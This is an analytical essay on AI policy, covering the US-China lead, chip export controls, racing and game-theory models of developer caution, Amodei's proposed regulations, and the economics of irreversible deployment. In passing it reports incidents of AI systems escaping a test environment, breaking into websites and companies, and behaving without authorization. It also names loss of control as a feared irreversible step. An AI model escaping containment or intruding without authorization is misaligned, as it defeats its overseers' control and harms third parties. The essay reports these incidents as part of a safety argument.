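If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose a little over three months of their lead. If they gave up a quarter, they would lose about six weeks. ChinaTalk's writer therefore expects limits on computing power to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. These estimates could be wrong if AI takes over more of AI research, because computing power might then produce progress faster than it has so far.

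Delaying the public release of finished models might not shrink the American lead over China at all. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American laboratories, though, so it wouldn't address Amodei's main concern.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A coding agent's actions also stay visible when its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese developer can check the copied code by running it. Coding is probably the worst skill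 to leak, because AI research and hacking mostly depend on it.

Stolen or published weights would give China even more, because a rival with the finished model doesn't need to imitate it. Anthropic is using part of its training delay to protect its weights from theft, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Huang wants more American open models, and Nvidia announced several the week he testified, Tom's Hardware reports. These models may help American start-ups, but Chinese companies can download them too.

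### Spending the lead

A lead is time that a country can spend on safety without falling behind. Let *L* be the lead in months and *s* the share of an American slowdown that passes through to China because it has less to copy. The longest total delay before China draws level is then

*D* = *L* / (1 − *s*).

With a seven-month lead, American developers could delay by seven months before China caught up, assuming their slowdown had no effect on China. If China slowed by half as much as they did, they could delay by fourteen months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability. To keep China from pulling ahead, a one-year delay would require China to slow by about 42 percent as much as the American developers, and a two-year delay by about 71 percent. Nobody has measured how much China would slow in response, so one extra year looks possible without an agreement,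 but counting on two would be risky.

Stopping the copying might widen the American lead to 13 months, but it wouldn't necessarily give the United States more time, because an American slowdown would then have much less effect on China. If none of the slowdown passed through to China (*s* = 0), the United States would have 13 months, about the same as with a seven-month lead and half the slowdown passing through. The wider lead is still better because it doesn't depend on a guess about *s*.

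It would be unwise for a government to use up the whole lead, since the estimates could be wrong by months. But catching up is easier than overtaking, because a Chinese company that drew level would have nobody left to follow and would need to advance with far fewer chips. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. A lead of that size could allow the slowdown Amodei wants, though it wouldn't improve safety if the companies kept racing.

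### What would winning mean?

Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate hearing on 3 December, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He could be right if AI takes over AI research, because the first country to get there might pull further ahead every month. But an AI that could turn a seven-month lead into permanent dominance could also do enormous damage if its developers lost control of it, so anyone who relies on this possibility can't easily dismiss the dangers. Trump says that the winner of the race wins everything and that the danger is a hoax, and it is hard to see how both could be true.

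Without a sudden takeoff, a lead of a few months probably wouldn't last. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but still lost its monopoly. 80,000 Hours reports that China will probably match Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months. A short lead can still matter in an emergency, for instance by letting defenders repair software before an adversary has an equally good hacking model. Using the lead well may therefore mean spending some of it on security.

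China may also care more about adopting AI widely than about having the best models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programs to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, although the army and security agencies want it as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Beijing accepts a lag of one to two years in models while it takes about a decade to catch up in chips, and hopes to win in the meantime by getting weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If so, America could lead in models and still lose through slow adoption, and slowing the development of frontier models would hardly affect the result.

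Spending figures partly support this account. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Meta plans capital expenditure of up to $145 billion this year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*. But Chinese companies also spend less because they can't get the chips. The Astral Codex Ten essay is also a year old, and Chinese leaders who doubted superintelligence in 2025 may take it more seriously now.

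### Should America sell China advanced chips?

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor they could control in whether China closes the gap. Chinese executives have said much the same. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, who said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on chip shipments. But Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

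China still gets a lot of computing power from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. In January the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off in order to protect its own chip industry. They instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Others use smuggled chips, and many rent the best chips in foreign data centers, which American rules allow. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data in suitcases, planning to train a model there and bring it home.

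Huang's best argument for selling chips to China is that a ban would build up China's own chip industry. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, could then grow at home until it competed everywhere. Thompson and his co-author add that China already dominates solar panels and electric cars, which it didn't invent. Huawei is already competing abroad and has bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government. Washington also has leverage over other countries as long as they depend on American chips, which it can withhold.

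The best argument against selling chips to China is that chips are what it lacks now. A chip sold to a Chinese technology company is in effect available to the army, because the government requires civilian and military industry to share technology. Huawei is a long way from replacing Nvidia. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. American buyers can't get all the chips they want, so Nvidia could sell many of the chips meant for China in the United States instead.

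Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 weakens both arguments. Sales can't keep China dependent if its government is determined to build its own industry, and they can't do much harm if Chinese companies don't buy. But those companies want the chips, whatever their government prefers. For the next few years the case against selling looks stronger, though Huang's case for selling will improve if Huawei catches up.

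Selling chips to China helps America win the AI race if winning means that the world's AI runs on American hardware, but hurts if winning means having the best model. By the rule above, doubling China's computing power would shorten America's lead by just over three months, as much as halving America's computing power would. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Huang can defend the sales by arguing that the race is about infrastructure, but then he can't use a narrow gap between models as a reason not to slow down. He also has money at stake, since customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July, according to the Observer.

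Amodei's positions on chip controls and pacing are easier to reconcile, because chip controls widen the lead over China and pacing uses up some of it. He too has an interest in the outcome, since his company would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

Congress seems to be moving toward Amodei's view. On 3 December Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he denied that the company had knowingly diverted any. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that two bills to tighten export controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support in both parties. Amodei backs both bills. Huang also told the senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*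 (2026). This admission is awkward for someone who asks Congress to trust his judgment about China, though it doesn't refute his case for sales.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump rejects a slowdown, so Washington has given Beijing nothing to reciprocate. After Trump and Xi Jinping ended their summit on 25 September, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Another exchange is due by November. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

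In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Nothing the governments have announced limits how fast anyone may build AI.

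Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before even the warning channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might qualify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

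Amodei's terms would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps its export controls. Beijing would have to accept limits and stay behind. It can also retaliate against tighter controls by restricting rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones. Access to chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for limits it can verify, but Amodei doesn't want to sell them at all, and Huang would sell many of them without asking for limits.

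## What does competition do to a developer's caution?

Many safety researchers believe that rivalry makes each AI developer less careful than it would choose to be without rivals. This can happen even when executives aren't reckless. A company that would otherwise spend a year testing a model may settle for a month because it expects a competitor to launch in two months. If this is right, the restraint that Huang and Zuckerberg expect from individual companies will weaken as the gaps between companies narrow, and the size of a company's lead will predict its conduct better than its promises do.

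### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

*c* − *s*,

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Safety lowers the score because precautions take time and money.

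The teams may also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two fully hostile teams know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.0. Without a rival, the leader would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero. Here, complete safety would lower the leader's score from 1.4 to 0.4, and the weaker team could win by keeping its own safety just below 0.6. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions until the weaker team couldn't overtake it even by abandoning all of its own. The weaker team's highest possible score is 1.0, so the leader can keep its safety no higher than 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With a gap of 0.1 instead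 of 0.4, the risk is 90 percent. All of this risk comes from the leader's response to the weaker team, which never wins in either case.

Less hostile teams behave better, because a safe AI built by a rival is worth something to them. If the gap is Δ and the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing only if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which the leader can prevent by keeping its safety at Δ/*e*. Halving the hostility therefore does as much for safety as doubling the lead. If the teams in the example were half as hostile, the leader could afford safety of 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

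Armstrong and colleagues also calculated what happens when teams know less about one another. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows them all |
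|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | Full | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | Half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | Half | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows that it is weak, or that it is leading but a rival is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

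In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to the safest case in their racing model, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That protection has largely gone, because companies now publish test scores for each new model and OpenAI has begun to publish how its perplexity has improved over time. In the racing model, more information of this kind could make a close and hostile race more dangerous. But companies can't agree on capability thresholds without a common measure, and Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes trust harder.

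The 60 percent figure comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast. In the model, the race happens once, the first AI decides everything, every team is equally hostile to every other, and there are no customers, courts or governments. Full hostility is also an extreme assumption for American companies, whose leaders would presumably prefer a competitor's success to a catastrophe. Only the direction of the effects carries over to the real industry, and even that depends on the assumption that safety always slows development, which Amodei disputes.

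### Would a company be careful if its rivals were?

A company may rush because it wants to get ahead of careful rivals, or only because it fears that careless ones will leave it behind. Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game. In the tables below, each cell lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

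**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Company rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by being careful. In the assurance game, the company wants to be careful if its rival is and to rush if its rival does. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice when

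4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above one half.

This is why verification matters in an assurance game. Two companies that both want to be careful can still rush because neither trusts the other, and reliable evidence of each other's precautions would be enough to change their behavior. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would not change their behavior, because a company that knew its rival was being careful would still gain by rushing. The companies would also need to face a penalty, and with these payoffs, any fine worth more than 1 would make care the better choice.

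Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make companies more willing to cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. Trust is the *p* in the calculation, and the other four are the numbers in the tables. Exposure, for example, is what a careful company loses when its rival rushes. If the careful company got 0 instead of 1 in that case, it would need to be two-thirds sure, rather than half sure, that its rival would be careful before being careful itself. Askell and colleagues want people to correct mistaken beliefs that make the game look worse than it is, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do.

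AI executives often talk as if they were in an assurance game. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories are doing, which is almost exactly the problem players face in such a game. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Anthropic had already pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed that as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say much the same things, since it gains whenever its rivals are careful. The companies' actions are therefore better evidence of which game they are in than their statements.

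### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before building more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the racing model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

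OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can use an equally dangerous model without them. But if every company adopted it, they could all lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful developer. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar decline, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

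Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defends changing such documents in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares company safety commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults and improve it. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and he doubts that AI will allow that much time. He suggests that critics ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

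He is right that a company should be free to correct a useless rule, but the reason for a revision matters more than how often revisions happen. A company that relaxes a rule because tests showed less danger is responding to evidence about safety. Anthropic's February revision made its caution depend on its competitors' progress, which doesn't affect how dangerous Anthropic's own models are. The company could reply that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would lose its influence and the world would be no safer. That may be true, but it supports the safety researchers' claim that rivalry makes developers less careful.

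### The pauses and delays of 2026

The companies' recent conduct fits the claim less neatly, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down without waiting for their rivals.

| When | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
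| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after further incidents |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concern about unauthorized behavior |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining and suspended the general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei |

Heath (2026) describes the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted rollout among a series of incidents across the industry. A company that always did better by rushing would not have stopped on any of these occasions. But OpenAI stopped after its systems had already misbehaved, which suggests that visible failures can overcome competitive pressure but doesn't show that the company was careful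 beforehand. The pauses may also have been somewhat less of a sacrifice than they seemed. Pausing training frees computing power, and Siddiqui reports that in September demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company closed its $200 subscription to new customers. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the halted model.

Anthropic's training delay is the better counterexample because no incident forced it. The company is also unusually frank about the drawbacks of caution in its share prospectus. Tech Trenches quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to list every conceivable risk in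 a prospectus, but this is the same trade-off that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, and Anthropic accepted some of the disadvantage anyway.

The six-week delay is small compared with the company's recent acceleration. METR estimated that the company was moving at about double its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a year minus six weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay is evidence that a leading company will give something up, but not that competition has stopped pushing it forward.

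Google did not visibly slow down. Freedom Bunker notes that Gemini 4 Neon, the last of Google's four autumn releases, came first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's gains the day before Amodei published his November essay. Anthropic wanted Congress to limit that process. Nothing in Google's release schedule suggests that it followed its rivals' example of restraint. This doesn't prove that Google took advantage of their restraint, since it must have begun work on those models well before November.

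The record looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI stop without their rivals for weeks or a few months at a time, but they make longer commitments conditional on what their rivals do. The pattern also fits a weaker explanation, that the companies stop for just as long as public alarm makes it worthwhile.

### Competing on safety

The best reply to the racing model is that safety can help a company win. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this, because he expects staff and customers to prefer careful companies. The model can include this benefit. Suppose it offsets half of safety's effect on a team's score, so that each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit. The leader in the earlier example could then choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without falling behind, and the risk would fall from 60 to 20 percent. Competition would stop being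 dangerous only if the benefit offset the whole effect.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another's precautions. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators shortly after Anthropic did. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step toward a common standard, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom and presents the Race to the Top as a way to counteract it.

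thezvi thinks the two races come as a package. Anthropic has to build extremely capable models to have the influence Amodei describes, and other companies respond by building more capable models as well as by copying its safeguards. The blogger considers this a bad exchange, because even Anthropic's safeguards seem to him badly inadequate. He also points out that Amodei's strategy doesn't require being in front. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can lead by example from behind, only less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat further back and keep much of its influence on safety.

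Competition on safety also favors precautions that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company has invited evaluators in, but not whether it has protected its weights properly or how often its agents break the rules during training. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Until then, nobody choosing between Google and a competitor could take the break-ins into account. Competition can also lower standards. If Anthropic's good practices put pressure on other companies, its decision to drop its pause pledge made it easier for them not to offer one.

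### Amodei's five principles

Amodei doesn't think the Race to the Top is enough. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. According to Diario TI, the law he proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | Main difficulty |
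|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses each new frontier model when it begins to train it or use it internally, and reports serious incidents | A company can write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little |
| Testing and audits | Agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security | Leading companies already run such tests, so much depends on what officials do with the results |
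| Embedded evaluators | Every company gives outside experts access similar to an employee's | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next ones | A company might advance in many small steps |
| Pacing | Officials block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Nobody has set the thresholds |

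The evaluators would supply the trustworthy evidence about rivals that an assurance game lacks. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential, and AI evaluators could likewise confirm that a company takes its precautions without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. That would avoid some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in information about capabilities. The power to block training, release or internal use would supply the penalty that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that officials would have to follow clear procedures before using this power.

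thezvi supports the principles but worries that the first two lack teeth. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to. He adds that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, alongside the policy it actually follows. A common measure of capability would also be hard to police. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

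### What a waiting period would do

The 60-to-90-day wait is the most original of the five ideas. Amodei likens it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Safety and security work would be exempt, so researchers could study a new model before it helped design its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Requiring a wait before each new AI model can help build the next would matter most if AI research becomes very fast. With a 60-day wait, a company could build at most six successive models a year this way, even if the research itself took no time. A 90-day wait would allow four. The wait would matter less today, when people still do much of the work and training a new model takes months, so it is mostly a precaution against a future acceleration. It also wouldn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last. If the law covered only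 large improvements, a company could make many small ones without waiting.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety, security and alignment research. By the same arithmetic, this allows up to 26 links a year, and Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and that the company hasn't said whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the new model did. The objection is strong because much safety research overlaps with work that makes models more capable. Making a coding agent follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, and it also makes the agent more useful for building the next model. Embedded evaluators could help by inspecting the records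 without publishing them. But Anthropic has already redacted, for commercial reasons, much of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders have some reason to doubt how much the evaluators could report.

### The White House Accord and antitrust law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomes it because it promotes industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

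An agreement without penalties can still be useful in an assurance game, where a company will be cautious if it is confident enough that its rivals will be too. A single list of promises shared by all six companies is better than six different lists, and an auditor could provide evidence of whether companies are keeping some of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies would sign the accord and then carry on as before. The accord doesn't limit speed, which is probably why both Amodei and Huang could sign it.

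American companies that wanted to go further by themselves would face antitrust problems. An agreement between competitors to delay their products restricts supply, and it may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defense because antitrust law assumes that competition benefits the public, and said that arguments against competition should be made to Congress. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

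This does not rule out all cooperation. Any company may slow down alone, and competitors have much more freedom to share safety research or develop common standards than to agree on launch dates. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei urged companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, and argued that permanent evaluators would make those standards easier to verify. But the pause Altman discussed with his staff is the kind of agreement most likely to need Congress's protection. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other.

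Armstrong and colleagues go further and suggest that rival teams merge or work on joint projects. OpenAI promised a version of this in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI is much less specific in *Our principles*, where it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. A full merger of the leading companies would reduce the pressure to race more than anything else in the model, but it would also put the most powerful AI in very few hands, and antitrust officials would almost certainly challenge it.

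### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics say that Amodei wants a law to make his competitors wait. Whether the waiting period would favor Anthropic depends on how Congress defines "much more capable". If it means much more capable than the same company's previous model, leaders and followers wait equally long and their order stays the same. If it means much more capable than the best model any company has built, only the leader has to wait, and a follower can use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the second definition could erase most of the leader's advantage, and a company that wanted the law to protect its lead would ask for the first.

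The suspicion that Anthropic's public and private positions differ has more support. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37-page text soon leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official then said the company would change the wording on state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, still thinks Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight.

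The draft bill undermines Amodei's claim to want strict rules, but it doesn't fit the theory that he wants to burden his competitors either, because rules that weak would hardly have slowed anyone. The bill looks more like an attempt to replace many state laws with one light national law, which the backers of Leading the Future also want. Anthropic may have been offering what it thought a Republican Congress would pass, and Amodei may be asking for more now because Democrats are about to take control. The bill Anthropic supports next year should show which document better reflects its aims.

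### Who would check the regulator?

Le Pogam, the co-founder of Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about making officials trustworthy. An agency with power to stop any frontier model could use it to favor companies that please the president, or to demand access to their systems for its own purposes. It could also misjudge the dangers. A government that considers them a hoax might approve every model and give the public false confidence, while a frightened one might keep extending the waiting period until it became a ban.

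This is a good reason to limit the agency's powers, but not to go without an agency. Congress could require the agency to publish its thresholds in advance and explain each decision, limit how many times it can extend a wait, and let companies appeal to a court. Anthropic's leaked draft would have addressed Le Pogam's concern by requiring a judge's order before the government could stop a model, but the standard it set was so high that officials could rarely have acted in time. A better compromise might let the agency block a model immediately for a few weeks but require a judge's approval to block it for longer.

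The objection also applies to the present arrangement. Executives under strong pressure from rivals now decide whether to train or release each frontier model, and they answer mainly to their boards and shareholders. An official may be less competent and more political than these executives, but doesn't lose market share by refusing to approve a model.

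## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

The last premise in the case for speed is that people can repair the damage when a mistake gets through. They usually can when a company runs the model itself, as OpenAI showed when it replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Other steps might be impossible to reverse. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, and their work shows when irreversibility is a good reason to wait.

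### The value of keeping a choice open

People who preserve a wilderness can still build on it later, but they can't restore it once they have built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preservation therefore has an extra value if people may later learn more about what the land is worth. This extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. The economist Claude Henry, who studied a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests, proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the three conditions for option value.

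Suppose a company can deploy an AI system now or one period later. The system yields a benefit of 10 in each period, but it has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 150 in the second period.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) | 4 |
| Wait, learn whether the system is safe, and deploy only if it is | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
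| Deploy now and withdraw the system after one period if it is harmful | 10 + (0.9 × 10) | 19 |
| Wait but learn nothing | Deploying later is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = −6, so the company never deploys | 0 |

The company should wait only if deployment is irreversible and it would learn something by waiting. If it can withdraw a harmful system in time, deploying now is worth 19 and waiting is worth 9. If it would learn nothing by waiting, deploying now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0. The example shows the mistake Henry described. A planner who looks only at the average result for the second period, −6, compares 4 with 0 and deploys, overlooking that a company that waits can choose to deploy only in the good case.

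More generally, let *B* be the benefit per period, *p* the chance of harm and *H* its cost. Waiting is better if

*p* × *H* > *B*,

which means that the expected harm avoided is larger than the benefit given up in the meantime. Here it is 15 against 10. If the chance of harm fell below 6.7 percent, the company should deploy at once.

Tests miss some harmful systems, and attempts to withdraw a system sometimes fail. Waiting is better than deploying now only if it reveals more than two thirds of the harmful systems. If the company deploys now but can withdraw the system one time in three, deploying is as good as waiting. For a harm of 1,500, though, withdrawal would have to work 93 percent of the time to match waiting. A dependable way to stop a system can therefore be more useful than a delay, but the larger the possible harm, the more dependable it has to be.

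Irreversibility doesn't always favor waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later. A seriously ill person is in roughly this position.

### Which steps in AI are irreversible?

Safety-focused people usually name four steps that might be impossible to reverse, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

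| Step | Why people might be unable to go back | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Certain, though the harm depends on the model |
| Full recursive self-improvement | People may no longer understand how each model came about | A forecast, since only a partial form exists |
| Loss of control | AI systems could prevent people from shutting them down | People recovered from the known cases; a permanent loss is a forecast |
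| Gradual transfer of decisions to AI | People may lose the skills and power to take decisions back | A plausible mechanism with little measurement |

The theory applies best to publishing a model's weights. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, spend several months observing how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. Customers can use the model during the wait, so waiting sacrifices less benefit than in the basic example. If access through the developer's servers provides 8 of the 10 units of benefit in the first period, waiting is worth 17.

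Holding back a model's weights still has a drawback, because businesses value models they can run themselves. Newcomer reports that at Factory, a company that sells coding agents, open models' share of the text processed grew from almost nothing at the start of 2026 to well over 10 percent. A developer also gains little by holding back weights if a competitor has already published an equally capable model. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for a model that would be clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download.

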